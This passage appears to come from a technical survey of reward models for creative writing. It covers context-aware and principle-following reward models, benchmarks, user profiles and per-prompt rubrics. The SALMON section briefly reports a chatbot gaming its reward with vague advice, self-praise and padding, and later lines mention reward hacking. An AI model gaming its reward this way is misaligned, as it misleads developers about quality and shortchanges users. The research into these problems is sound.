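Pitis and colleagues made the fine-tuned model by further training the 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model on one example from each pair, with criteria and with scenarios. They also included 13,333 ordinary comparisons with a generic context such as "Overall quality" or "No context provided." The model's RPR scores overstate its ability, because the training and test examples came from the same process. Multifaceted Bench is a fairer test, since other researchers built it and the model hadn't trained on it. Its contexts are system prompts, and the fine-tuned model's lead there is smaller but still large. GPT-4 Turbo's scores are probably a little too low, because it rated each response separately and the researchers broke ties at random.

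All four models did better with a criterion than with a scenario. A scenario leaves the model to work out what the situation requires, and a user's brief is usually closer to a scenario. For example, a user may say that the piece is for a funeral on Thursday but not think to ask for short sentences.

These results show that a model can learn to use a brief, but not how well it would do so with creative writing. The preferences are synthetic, mostly in English, and limited to single exchanges. Human checking covered only 200 examples and was done by the researchers themselves, who agreed with the labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios. Pitis and colleagues deliberately chose clear examples, and acknowledge that this made judging rather easy once the context is known. In the pizza example, it is enough to match the criterion's topic to the response's, but a good eulogy and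 a good magazine story about the same beekeeper differ mostly in ways other than topic.

### Models that ignore the brief

A model can do well on such examples and still fall back on its usual preferences when given an unusual brief. To check for this, Pitis and colleagues added two strange criteria to existing preference datasets. One called for nonsense and random ratings, so a model that followed it should match the recorded preference about half the time. On real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 Turbo matched the recorded preference 49.8% of the time, but a reward model called UltraRM matched it 71.8% of the time.

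Under the other criterion, which was for bad examples, the model had to rate poor responses higher, so agreement with the original preference should be low. On a dataset called Preference Bench, the smaller Llama 3 Instruct model (8B) still agreed 86.5% of the time, compared with 30.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 29.3% for the fine-tuned model. Some creative briefs are similar, such as one for a deliberately terrible opening line or a bedtime story dull enough to put a child to sleep, though few users want nonsense or bad writing.

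The closest later test with real preferences is in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025), which used 10,794 comparisons by users of the LMArena website, 18% of them on creative writing and literature. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o wrote criteria favouring one response and criteria favouring the other. GPT-4.1 chose the response the criteria favoured 95.7% of the time when the user had also chosen it, and 89.3% when the user had chosen the other. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 95.1% and 83.3%. These newer models usually followed the criteria, but their error rates more than doubled when the criteria went against the user's choice.

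Jia and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for the task, and it scored 97.0% and 97.5%, with no such gap. However, it compared both responses at once. A version that scored each response separately, as reward models usually do, reached only 78.4% and 76.0%. GPT-4o also wrote the test's criteria after seeing both responses, so they describe exactly how the two differ. Real briefs lack this advantage because users write them before any text exists.

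Models also tend to apply their own standards outside writing. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges modified definitions of unsafe content, but the judges mostly kept applying their own definitions.

### How well a program can guess

Judging responses is easier when the brief is known than when it has to be inferred. Pitis and colleagues tested inference on 1,000 real comparisons from the Chatbot Arena website, where nobody had recorded the context. GPT-4 read the prompt and both responses and guessed the most likely criterion. The guess raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which response the user had chosen, its criterion raised the accuracy to 90.9%. That isn't a usable method, because the criterion may give away the answer. Still, the gap suggests that much of the benefit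 of a brief comes from information that isn't in the prompt.

General knowledge about a group of prompts can help more. The researchers wrote one fixed sentence for each category of the RewardBench benchmark, much as a developer might write a system prompt. With these sentences, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.1%.

They also tried to infer a user's profile from past choices. GPT-4 Turbo first labelled the RPR test set as five imaginary users would, following a written profile of each. Then, from a few of each user's labelled choices, it wrote its own profile of that user, which the fine-tuned model used to predict the user's other choices.

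| Information about the user | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| True profile | 80.3% |

The benefit varied a lot between users. For one user, accuracy rose from 31.3% with no profile to 76.4% with a profile inferred from 32 choices, because the model's default preferences were nearly the opposite of that user's. For another, it rose only from 53.0% to 60.5%, and even the true profile gave 67.2%. GPT-4 Turbo both simulated the users and wrote the profiles, so real people would probably be harder to summarise.

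Many systems skip the written profile and put the user's past choices directly into the reward model's input. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested such models by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a user's history. The swapped history describes someone with the opposite preferences, yet about 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The histories did raise accuracy in training, so the models were using something in them, perhaps the topics the user had asked about. The paper's own method uses the history to adjust a small part of the model's weights, which improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over earlier methods. Developers can run the swap test on any model of this kind. A written profile has the further advantage that the user can read and correct it.

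Inferring a preference and acting on it also seem to be partly separate skills. *CUPID* (2025) tests whether models can learn context-dependent preferences from earlier conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at inferring them, but DeepSeek-R1 was best at writing responses that satisfied them. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward functions on pooled comparisons and uses the context to weight them, so it doesn't need a written profile.

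### A reader's taste and a text's purpose

A profile of past choices mostly captures a person's taste, which can stay the same while the purpose changes from one request to the next. Purpose explains why one person would choose differently for a funeral and for a magazine. When two people choose differently for the same funeral, the cause is probably taste or chance. In the reversal test, taste is part of d, the disagreement between readers who have the same brief.

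*Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal et al., 2025) describes a judge that predicts each expert's verdicts on stories separately instead of averaging them. Three experts had answered five yes-or-no questions about each of 48 stories, such as whether the story avoids clichés, for a total of 720 verdicts. Training measures how much the model's assessment shifts when it reads an expert's explanation, and a second model uses the size of that shift to predict the verdict.

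The largest version, with 7 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.61 with the experts' verdicts, while GPT-5 reached 0.24 after seeing one example by the same expert. These figures need some caution because the shift depends on the expert's explanation, which wouldn't exist for a new story, and it is unclear what the tests used for it. If they used the real explanations, those would have partly revealed the verdicts.

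Even if the judge works as intended, it isn't given a brief. It might correctly predict that one expert will find a story original and another won't, but a parent can't tell from this whether the story will get a six-year-old to sleep. A reward that accounts for both the brief and the reader would have the form r(text, brief, reader).

The two are hard to separate completely, because an audience has tastes of its own. In the study by Marco and colleagues, lay readers and critics mostly valued different things, and the literature students fell on both sides. A brief that names "editors of a literary magazine" therefore already implies some taste. The trouble usually comes from applying the typist's own taste to a text meant for somebody else. If the granddaughter's profile records that she reads spare modern fiction with unresolved endings, that should have little influence on the bedtime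 story she wants for her son.

Current models are poor at telling when a user's lasting preference should guide an answer. Lu and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the user had the same preference and made the same request, but the preference should have guided the answer in only one of the two situations. When the models chose from four prepared replies, they got both situations right in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, they got both right in 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, and they usually applied the preference in both situations.

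One imaginary user drinks only hand-poured coffee, but has just enough credit left at a market for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply from a list, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee somewhere else later. A stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true without being applicable, cut Opus 5's misuse of preferences from 11.5% to 3.6% when it chose from a list, but the problem persisted in written answers.

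None of these requests were for creative writing, and another model graded the written answers. The results with prepared replies are more relevant to a reward model, which judges texts and doesn't write them. They suggest keeping the profile and the brief in separate fields, with an instruction to use the profile only on points the brief leaves open. If the user is also the only reader, as with a story for their own enjoyment, the profile should count for much more.

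### When the brief is missing or contradicts itself

A chatbot that lacks the purpose has to decide whether to ask. Let p be the probability that its best guess is right, L the cost of a wrong guess to the user, and k the cost of a question. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × L > k.

Suppose the chatbot is 60% sure that the bee request is for a eulogy, a wrong guess wastes ten minutes, and a question takes half a minute. Guessing would waste 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes on average, much longer than the question takes, so the chatbot should ask. For a limerick that the user can read and reject in ten seconds, it should write without asking. The game designed by Lin and colleagues has similar incentives, since the assistant loses points for booking the wrong flight but earns more if it books the right one without asking for help.

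During training there is usually nobody to ask. The developer can instead attach a brief to each vague prompt, preferably several different ones, and score each attempt by the brief that the writer model received. If the writer model has to work without a brief, the reward can be an average over the likely ones:

reward of text = sum of q(z) × r(text, z),

where q(z) is the estimated probability of brief z. If A is better than B by 1 for a eulogy and worse by 1 for a magazine, and a eulogy has a probability of 70%, A is ahead by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Unlike the Borda count that pooled training produces, this average takes account of the size of each difference.

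However, the scores under different briefs need a comparable scale. If eulogy scores are spread twice as widely as magazine scores, eulogies have twice the influence on the result. In a Bradley-Terry model, a wide spread also means that readers agree strongly, but they may not care strongly. Even on a comparable scale, the average can favour a generic text that is tolerable under every brief. That text may be the right answer to a vague request, but training shouldn't reward it when the brief is available.

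If a program fills in the missing criteria, some of them may be irrelevant. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether responses that meet a criterion also get better overall scores from a judge that isn't given the criterion. For writing, that judge should still be given the purpose. Otherwise the test could reject a criterion like "easy to follow by ear", which matters for a eulogy but hardly at all for a magazine piece.

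When Jia and colleagues removed some of the criteria, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the reversed preferences fell from 89.3% to 83.5%. It fell to 82.2% when they added irrelevant criteria, and to 72.1% when they replaced some with criteria that favoured the other response. Their own 4-billion-parameter model scored 93.5% with conflicting criteria after training on criteria damaged in these ways, and 89.5% without that training. In all these tests, most of the original criteria remained, so there was still a right answer. A real brief may not have one, for example if it asks for a separate anecdote for each of twelve grandchildren in under a hundred words.

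The developer can settle conflicts between sources in advance. What the user asks for now should normally override a profile built from old choices, and a system prompt may set limits that the user can't change, such as no frightening endings on a website for small children. For a conflict within the brief, the reward model can score the candidate texts under each reading. The conflict doesn't matter for those texts unless the ranking changes, in which case the chatbot should ask the user which reading they meant. In training, the developer can drop the prompt or split it into two, each with a consistent brief.

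## Training a reward model to follow an instruction

Once each prompt has a brief, the reward model has to learn to apply it. It can't learn this from ordinary comparisons, because they record which text a reader chose but not the standard the reader used. Developers need examples that pair a standard with a judgment, preferably including some in which changing the standard reverses the judgment. Pitis and colleagues trained their context-aware model on examples of this kind. Other training methods use different kinds of instructions and sources of labels, and some have the model write out its reasoning before scoring.

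### From fixed rules to changeable principles

The idea of training a reward model to follow an instruction came from work on safer chatbots. For *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), DeepMind wrote rules for its chatbot Sparrow and asked raters about each rule separately. It then trained a rule-conditional model, which takes a rule and a conversation and estimates whether the chatbot broke the rule. The paper reports that splitting good behaviour into rules made the raters' judgments more targeted and the rule-conditional model more efficient.

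*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the raters with a language model. The model chose the better of two responses according to each principle, and the gap between the log-probabilities of its two possible answers measured how strongly it preferred one. The researchers also wrote an opposite for every principle. Each training example contained a prompt, two responses and a few randomly chosen principles, some replaced by their opposites. The principle with the largest gap decided which response counted as better.

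Suppose the plain text about the grandmother, A, is ahead by 1.2 on "easy to follow by ear", and the literary text, B, is ahead by 0.5 on "original imagery". If the example includes both principles, the label is A. If "hard to follow by ear" replaces the first principle, B is ahead by 1.2 on that principle and the label is B. The texts are the same in both examples, so the reward model can only get both labels right by using the principles. The labelling rule is crude, though, because a text that wins narrowly on several principles still loses if the other wins clearly on one.

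The finished reward model gives one number, and the developer can change its principles while the writer model is training. Sun and colleagues' chatbot learned to raise its reward by giving vague advice, praising its own answers and adding unnecessary examples. They wrote a new principle against each habit and kept the same reward model, instead of collecting new human comparisons, which is the usual remedy. Reinforcement learning raised the chatbot's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4, from 6.91 to 7.37. LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta built from the same base model with about 1.4 million human preferences, scored 6.88.

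However, the training software mostly picked three principles at random for each prompt. A prompt for a eulogy could easily get "surprise the reader" but not "stay truthful". Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the best principles depend on the task, and leave choosing them to future work.

### Ranked lists under a stated principle

In June 2025, *RewardAnything* made following new principles the main goal. Its 200 principles, written by hand, cover content, structure, tone, logic and style. It used 150 for training and kept 50 for testing.

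Each training example consists of a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, ranked by how well they follow the principle. Four language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored every response from 1 to 5 and ranked the list. A program then took one model's ranking and looked for the longest series of responses whose order enough models agreed on, for example three of the four. This produced about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs, with no human checking.

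The reward model is a version of Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. It reads the principle, the prompt and the whole list at once, reasons in writing, and then gives scores and a ranking. The researchers trained it with GRPO, which here compares 20 attempts at evaluating the same list. Each attempt receives

reward = 0.15 × format + 0.85 × accuracy.

The format part checks, among other things, that the scores agree with the ranking. The accuracy part measures agreement with the four judges and penalises large errors more heavily. If the judges' scores for three responses are 5, 2 and 1, it penalises swapping the top two more than swapping the bottom two.

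The 50 unseen principles form a benchmark called RABench. It has 1,002 ranked lists, equivalent to 31,806 pairs, and two people approved each list. The reward model ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 82.5% for GPT-4.1, 80.7% for DeepSeek-V3 and 71.3% for Qwen3-8B before training. Ordinary supervised training on the same data, in which the model imitates correct evaluations, lowered accuracy to 62.3%. The researchers suspect that it led the model to memorise examples.

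So a small model can learn to apply principles it hasn't seen, at least as other language models understand them. The same four judges labelled the training lists and the test lists, and people could only approve or reject the result. A model can also do fairly well on the test by recognizing general quality. Ten models of very different ability wrote the responses, and the more capable ones probably followed most principles better. When the researchers removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy was still 67.4%. A model without the context gets about 50% on the reversal pairs that Pitis and colleagues built.

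One example from the paper shows how a principle about tone changes a score. The principle called for gentle teasing about the user's question, and the prompt was a request for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. The model scored a solemn refusal 1 out of 5, although it was a responsible answer. Two playful replies that also discouraged theft received 5 and 4.

The wording of a principle also affects how well the model judges responses. *RewardAnything* tested this on factual questions, pairing a short correct answer with a long, neatly formatted wrong one. The model was 82.5% accurate when the principle named only accuracy and 81.6% when it ranked accuracy above length, but did notably worse when it gave them equal weight. A principle that only listed two goals could do worse than "Good responses are preferred." The best principles gave rules for resolving conflicts between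 goals.

For the eulogy, the principle "moving and under four minutes" doesn't specify how to judge a moving text that takes five minutes. A better principle would be "It must take under four minutes to read aloud. Among texts that do, prefer the one that would most comfort her family."

### Yes-or-no principles from human comments

NVIDIA's researchers drew the principles for *RLBFF* from a dataset in which more than 7,000 annotators had written short comments on chatbot responses. DeepSeek-V3 turned each comment into principles, each marked yes or no, such as "includes inline comments: no" for a piece of code, and had to quote the words that supported each one. The researchers dropped the 13.8% of principles that a response met only partially, because "partially" could mean many different things.

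A principle stayed in the dataset only if all the annotators who commented on the response had made a similar point. This filter cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging duplicates. It makes the labels more reliable, but it favours qualities that everybody notices, most often clarity, accuracy and relevance. It discards a comment that only one annotator makes, such as that a story's last line echoes its first, and for literary writing these could be some of the most useful comments.

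The reward model reads a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts whether the answer is yes or no. Its score is

reward = log P(yes) − log P(no).

If the model assigns a 90% probability to "yes" for "comforts the family", the reward is log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. At 60%, it is about 0.4. The reward measures the model's confidence that the text meets the principle, which isn't quite the same as how well the text meets it. Two eulogies may both be clearly comforting even if one is much more comforting than the other.

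NVIDIA trained a scalar version, which answers immediately, and a version that reasons first. It also trained a Bradley-Terry model on the same prompts and responses, but without the principles. The scalar models take less than 0.1 seconds per task, and the reasoning models take more than 10 seconds.

| Reward model | Reads a principle | Reasons first | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
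| Bradley-Terry | No | No | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
| *RLBFF*, scalar | Yes | No | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| *RLBFF*, reasoning | Yes | Yes | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| *RewardAnything* | Yes | Yes | 83.1% | 62.6% | 73.5% |

RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a model recognises correct answers. NVIDIA's PrincipleBench has 487 pairs of responses in which three people agreed that one response met a principle and the other didn't. Its seven principles include clarity and lack of repetition.

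The scalar model scored 91.6% on PrincipleBench, only about ten pairs more than the Bradley-Terry model, which scored 89.5% without seeing any principle. In most of these pairs, the response that meets the principle would apparently be the better one even without the principle, so the benchmark hardly tests whether a model changes its judgment to fit a principle. The scoring was also stricter for models that compare responses side by side, because they had to choose correctly in both orders. Order affected the RewardAnything model's accuracy on JudgeBench, which was 77.1% when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second.

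That doesn't explain why NVIDIA's reasoning model did worse than its scalar one, since both rate responses individually. The researchers suggest that reasoning models, which developers train heavily on mathematics and programming, give too much weight to correctness. If so, the problem could be worse for fiction, where correctness often matters little.

Some evidence suggests that the method helps with creative tasks. NVIDIA used the reasoning version to train Qwen3-32B, and the model's creative score on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, rose from 68.6 to 71.7. When NVIDIA trained with the Bradley-Terry model instead, the score was 68.4. But the two reward models differed in their reasoning as well as their principles, so we can't tell which difference caused the gain.

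Later work has mostly replaced the single principle with a rubric. *OpenRubrics* (2025) trains one 8-billion-parameter model to write a rubric and another to apply it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a reward model to apply a given rubric. For each criterion, the training label is the median of scores from several frontier models, so one outlying score has little influence. *AdaPRA* (2026) lets the reward model revise the rubric it receives, though its tasks are in data science.

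A reward model can also be given instructions that don't specify the writing's purpose. *PIRA* (2025) gives a scalar reward model many instructions, but each describes a good response in general terms, with its own phrasing and emphasis. The variety is meant to balance the evaluation, and wouldn't help the model tell a eulogy from a magazine story.

NVIDIA seems to have kept a general standard of helpfulness for its main models. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes a conversation, a request and two responses, and scores the responses for helpfulness. The paper's description of the model doesn't include a principle among its inputs.

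### Making pairs by dropping requirements

All these models are for chatbots in general. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, developed a method called WRL specifically for writing, which needs no judge to label the pairs. They start with a request that has several requirements. A language model's answer to the full request becomes the preferred text. They then remove some requirements, and an answer to the shortened request becomes the rejected text. The reward model scores both against the full request:

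loss = −log sigmoid(r(full request, full answer) − r(full request, shortened answer)).

"Shortened answer" here means the answer to the shortened request, which may well be the longer text.

The original grandmother request has almost nothing to drop, so a developer first has to add requirements. For their test data, Ren and colleagues had a language model add five to each request, covering a mix of length, format, style and content. For the eulogy, the five might be:

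1. Mention the jars of honey she left on every doorstep in September.
2. Stay under 450 words.
3. Use no sentence longer than 20 words.
4. Speak as her granddaughter.
5. End by thanking the neighbours for coming.

The developer sends the request with all five requirements to a language model and saves the answer as the preferred text, then deletes the first and third requirements and sends the request again. The second answer becomes the rejected text, since it will probably contain a few long sentences and praise her kindness without mentioning the doorsteps. If the reward model scores the preferred text 0.8 and the rejected text 0.3 under the full request, the difference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. Training then widens the difference.

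Some requirements are poor choices to drop because the writer will probably meet them anyway. Few eulogies describe the person's last illness in detail, so deleting "leave out her last illness" may change nothing, and the label would then be arbitrary. Checking that each rejected text breaks a requirement would catch these pairs before they are used.

Ren and colleagues also used dropped requirements to build a test, WEval. DeepSeek-R1 answered each request with all five requirements, and then with one, two, three and four missing. The gold ranking puts the five answers in that order. The test has 550 such sets, and the main measure is

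rank correlation = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

Five texts make ten pairs. If a model swaps two neighbours in the ranking, it orders nine pairs correctly and one incorrectly, which gives a correlation of 0.8, or 80 on the scale in the table below.

| Ranked by | Rank correlation | Sets in exactly the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reward model (7B) | 94.6 | 78.0% |
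| Qwen2.5 as judge (72B) | 93.6 | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5 as judge (7B) | 85.4 | 60.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 82.5 | 45.3% |
| Human annotators | 95.7 | 79.4% |

Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as a reward model raised its correlation by about 9 points over using the original model as a judge. The trained model roughly matched a judge ten times its size, though the larger judge was slightly better at getting the whole order right. The trained model still scored 92.5 when GPT-4o wrote the test answers and 91.2 when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, so it hadn't merely learned patterns specific to DeepSeek-R1.

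Ren and colleagues then used the reward model to train writer models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's score rose from 57.0 to 64.4 on WritingBench, a benchmark of varied writing tasks, and from 53.0 to 59.0 on its literature and art tasks. Much of the overall gain would have come without the new reward model, since training with the untrained 7B judge as the reward reached 62.1 overall. A stronger writer model, Qwen3-8B, improved only from 74.9 to 76.2.

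### Adherence and literary quality

The gold ranking depends only on how many requirements the writer didn't receive. WEval therefore measures how well a reward model detects missing requirements, and gives little evidence of whether it recognises good writing. By this method, a dull eulogy that mentions the honey and obeys the sentence limit should score higher than one that would move the mourners but breaks the limit with two 25-word sentences.

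The human result of 95.7 doesn't settle this, because the annotators were told to rank texts by how many requirements they met, ahead of general impressions such as fluency or coherence. All three annotators had a background in computer science. Their high score shows that people can see which requirements are missing, which is useful but not surprising.

When one language model writes both texts in a training pair, they are usually about equally fluent, so the reward model also rarely has to choose between a beautiful text that misses a requirement and a clumsy one that meets them all. Every requirement counts equally too, even though a family would probably forgive a eulogy for running twenty words over but not for inventing a childhood memory.

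On LongWriter, a separate benchmark of long texts, the writer model Distill-Qwen-14B improved from 70.0 to 76.3 in breadth and depth after WRL training, but its coherence fell from 94.4 to 92.7 and its clarity from 92.1 to 90.6. The other models mostly improved on these measures, so this is only weak evidence that better adherence can reduce quality somewhat.

Despite these problems, the method is a cheap way to teach a reward model the constraints in a brief. It can also cover some of the audience and tone, since Ren and colleagues suggest requirements such as writing for elementary students and evoking empathy. But a developer would need other training data to teach the model which of two complete eulogies is better.

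Dropping requirements also never reverses the preference between two texts. The fuller answer is always labeled as better, so the reward model might learn to give high scores to texts packed with specific details, whatever the request. One remedy is to replace a requirement instead of deleting it. The developer could ask for one text "for her funeral" and another "for a literary magazine", then train on the pair under both briefs, labeling the funeral text as better under the first and the magazine text as better under the second. Pitis and colleagues use similar reversal pairs.

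The labels would need checking, because a text written for the magazine might be the better eulogy. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preferences in users' histories, they kept a case only if every user who fitted the new history would prefer the other response. A few human readers could check the labels for briefs in the same way.

### Choosing the input and the output

A developer can write a general rule such as "easy to follow by ear" once, apply it to every eulogy, and change it during training if the writer model starts to exploit it. But somebody has to decide which rules suit each brief and which take priority.

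Requirements work well for the parts of a brief that a reader can check, such as a word limit or a name that must appear. They come directly from the request, and dropping them produces almost unlimited training pairs. They work much less well for the purpose itself, because a text meant to comfort someone can meet every requirement and still fail to comfort them.

A scenario, such as "I'll read this at her funeral on Thursday", keeps the purpose and is closest to what users write. It is harder to apply than an explicit criterion, although the model Pitis and colleagues trained on both handled them almost equally well. It therefore seems best to give the reward model the scenario along with any firm requirements, and to train it on examples that have one, the other or both.

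The choice of output is harder, because the evidence conflicts. A scalar model is clearly faster. A training run with 10,000 prompts and six attempts at each needs 60,000 scores. At 0.1 seconds per score, this takes under two hours, and at 10 seconds it takes about a week, although a developer can run many at once. A reasoning model can save time by scoring a group of texts together, as the RewardAnything model does, but their order may then affect the scores.

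Reasoning may help a reward model apply unfamiliar instructions. The RewardAnything model's accuracy on unseen principles fell from 81.9% to 73.9% when the researchers turned its reasoning off, though this comparison is a little unfair because they had trained the model to reason. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which reasoning reward models generalised better than Bradley-Terry models, which should reduce reward hacking. *Beyond Correctness* also found a large advantage for reasoning models on subjective writing preferences, though its tests did not include briefs.

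*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It compared 4-billion-parameter reward models that reasoned before answering with ones that answered at once, using the Elo ratings (higher is better) of the models trained on their rewards. Before the reward models had any special training, the reasoning one produced the better peak result. After training, the one that answered at once led by 961 to 803. The model trained on the reasoning reward had also fallen from that peak to 501 by step 460.

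The same paper found that the most accurate reward model isn't always the best one to train with. A developer who can afford it should therefore train a small writer model on each type of reward and have people compare the texts.

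## Writing a rubric for each prompt

A trained reward model's criteria for a good eulogy are spread across billions of numbers, so nobody can read them. A developer can instead list the criteria for success on one particular prompt and have a judge score every attempt against them. American schools tried this approach long before anyone trained a language model on rewards, and they soon discovered its drawbacks.

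### Primary trait scoring

Examiners in the 1970s mostly gave essays either one overall mark (holistic scoring) or separate marks for several qualities, which they then added up (analytic scoring, as on Diederich's scale). Both methods usually apply the same standard to every assignment, so a letter of complaint and a ghost story earn marks for the same things.

Richard Lloyd-Jones's 1977 essay *Primary Trait Scoring* describes an alternative that he helped develop for the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Examiners start from what a piece of writing should do for its reader and identify the quality that matters most for doing it, called the primary trait. They then write a scoring guide for that one assignment, with sample papers and a description of the work they expect at each level.

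In one exercise, pupils saw a picture of children jumping on an overturned boat and had to describe the scene to a friend, with strong feeling, as one of the children or a bystander would. The primary trait was imaginative expression of feeling through a point of view. Graders therefore used criteria such as whether the pupil kept to the chosen point of view and used dialogue. These criteria would be irrelevant for a letter to a landlord.

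Lloyd-Jones estimated that each guide takes 60 to 80 hours of work, and each is of little use for any other assignment. At that rate, writing guides for all 19,000 prompts in the *Writer-R1* training set would take more than a million hours. Language models have made it practical to write a guide for every prompt, though the guides are not necessarily as good.

### Two rubrics for the grandmother request

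Suppose the grandmother request comes with the full brief for the eulogy. A short rubric might have four criteria, and the judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 on each:

| Eulogy criterion | Weight | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says who she was to the people in the room | 3 | Praise that would fit any grandmother | A detail about her, but no connection to the listeners | Something she did that the listeners saw or received |
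| Keeps to the facts the family supplied | 3 | Invents an event or a quotation | Adds a small detail, such as the weather | Adds nothing |
| Makes sense on one hearing | 2 | Depends on an event it never explains | Has a sentence over 25 words or an unclear "she" | Has neither problem |
| Ends with comfort | 2 | Ends on a loss or an open question | Ends on a consolation that would fit any funeral | Ends on something of hers that the listeners still have |

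If the same person wants a short story for a literary magazine, almost everything changes:

| Magazine criterion | Weight | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the reader something to find out | 3 | Announces its subject | Opens with a scene that raises no question | Raises a question in the first three sentences |
| Shows people through what they do | 3 | Describes them with adjectives | Shows an action and then explains it | Shows an action and leaves the reader to interpret it |
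| Avoids the usual bee imagery | 2 | Two or more stock images, such as golden honey | One stock image | No stock images |
| Ends without a lesson | 2 | States a moral | Stops on an image unrelated to the rest | Returns to an earlier detail and leaves something open |

If text A, the plain one, ends with a conventional farewell, it might score 1, 1, 1 and 0.5 as a eulogy, for a reward of (3 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 10 = 0.90. As a magazine story, it might score 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, for a reward of 0.35. Text B, the literary one with the unexplained empty hive, might get 0.15 as a eulogy and 0.85 as a story, so A would rank higher as a eulogy and B as a story.

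The levels describe things a judge can point to in the text. Two judges may well disagree about whether a eulogy is moving, but they should mostly agree on whether it mentions something the listeners received from her. A program can check the brief's time limit without a judge by counting the words.

Even with these rubrics, a generic text about gentle hands and a love that outlives us all could earn 0.60 as a eulogy, though it would get no points for saying who she was. Half of that score would come from the second criterion, because a text with no facts can't get any wrong. Truthfulness might work better as a condition a text must meet before it earns any points.

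### Criteria generated from the request

WritingBench, released in 2025, tests models using a rubric written for each prompt. According to *Writer-R1*, the current version has 1,000 requests from six broad domains, such as law, education and literature, and 100 subdomains. A language model writes five criteria for each request. A judge then scores the response from 1 to 10 on each criterion and must support each score with passages from the response. The criteria for a legal notice therefore differ from those for a poem, as in primary trait scoring.

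The benchmark's "query-dependent" criteria aren't quite purpose-dependent, because a model writes them from the request alone. If the request is vague, the rubric has to be based on an assumed purpose, so it can be precise and still be wrong for the user. The developer should therefore give the model the full brief.

### How Writer-R1 builds and uses a rubric

*Writer-R1* trains a writer model with generated rubrics. Its researchers suspected that a language model has to do too much at once when it writes a whole rubric in one call, so they split the work into three steps.

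In the discovery step, the model proposes 15 to 20 dimensions of quality for the request. It explains what each one covers, why it matters and how a judge could observe it. At least half must be specific to the request. For the eulogy, the list might include accuracy about her life, specific memories, warmth, tenderness, thanks to the neighbours and sentences that are easy to read aloud.

In the consolidation step, the model cuts the list to 5–8 dimensions by merging those that measure the same thing, such as warmth and tenderness, and dropping marginal ones.

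In the last step, the model handles each remaining dimension in a separate call and writes 5 to 8 levels for it, from clear failure to full success. Each level covers two points, such as 1–2 or 3–4, and its description should rest on evidence in the text. The reward is then

reward = sum of the scores / sum of the maximum scores.

Suppose three dimensions have 8, 6 and 5 levels, for maximum scores of 16, 12 and 10, and a eulogy scores 13, 9 and 5. Its reward is 27 / 38, or 0.71. The dimension with eight levels counts 1.6 times as much as the one with five, only because the model wrote more levels for it. A developer who wants weights that reflect the purpose would have to set them separately.

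The software attaches the rubric to the request, so during training the writer model also receives the standard that the judge will apply. For new requests, a smaller model called RubricGen-4B writes the rubric, so the user only has to type the request.

The researchers expanded 6,000 existing prompts to 19,000. They used about 15,000 of them for fine-tuning, in which the language model Qwen3-32B wrote five responses to each prompt and the writer model learned to imitate the one with the highest rubric score. They used the other 4,000 or so for reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each prompt. Qwen3-32B also wrote all the rubrics and judged all the attempts, so any blind spot it has probably affects every stage.

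### What the gains show

The most useful evidence is a comparison of training methods on a 4-billion-parameter writer model. The scores are from WritingBench, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Overall | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning without rubrics | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning with one-call rubrics | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 | 0.78 |
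| Fine-tuning with three-step rubrics | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.84 |

Rubrics from a single call added nothing to fine-tuning, while rubrics from the three steps added 0.091. Reinforcement learning added 0.047 with either kind of rubric. In literature and art, it added 0.13 with the single-call rubrics and 0.07 with the three-step ones, which suggests that even a rubric written in a single call can give a useful reward for creative work.

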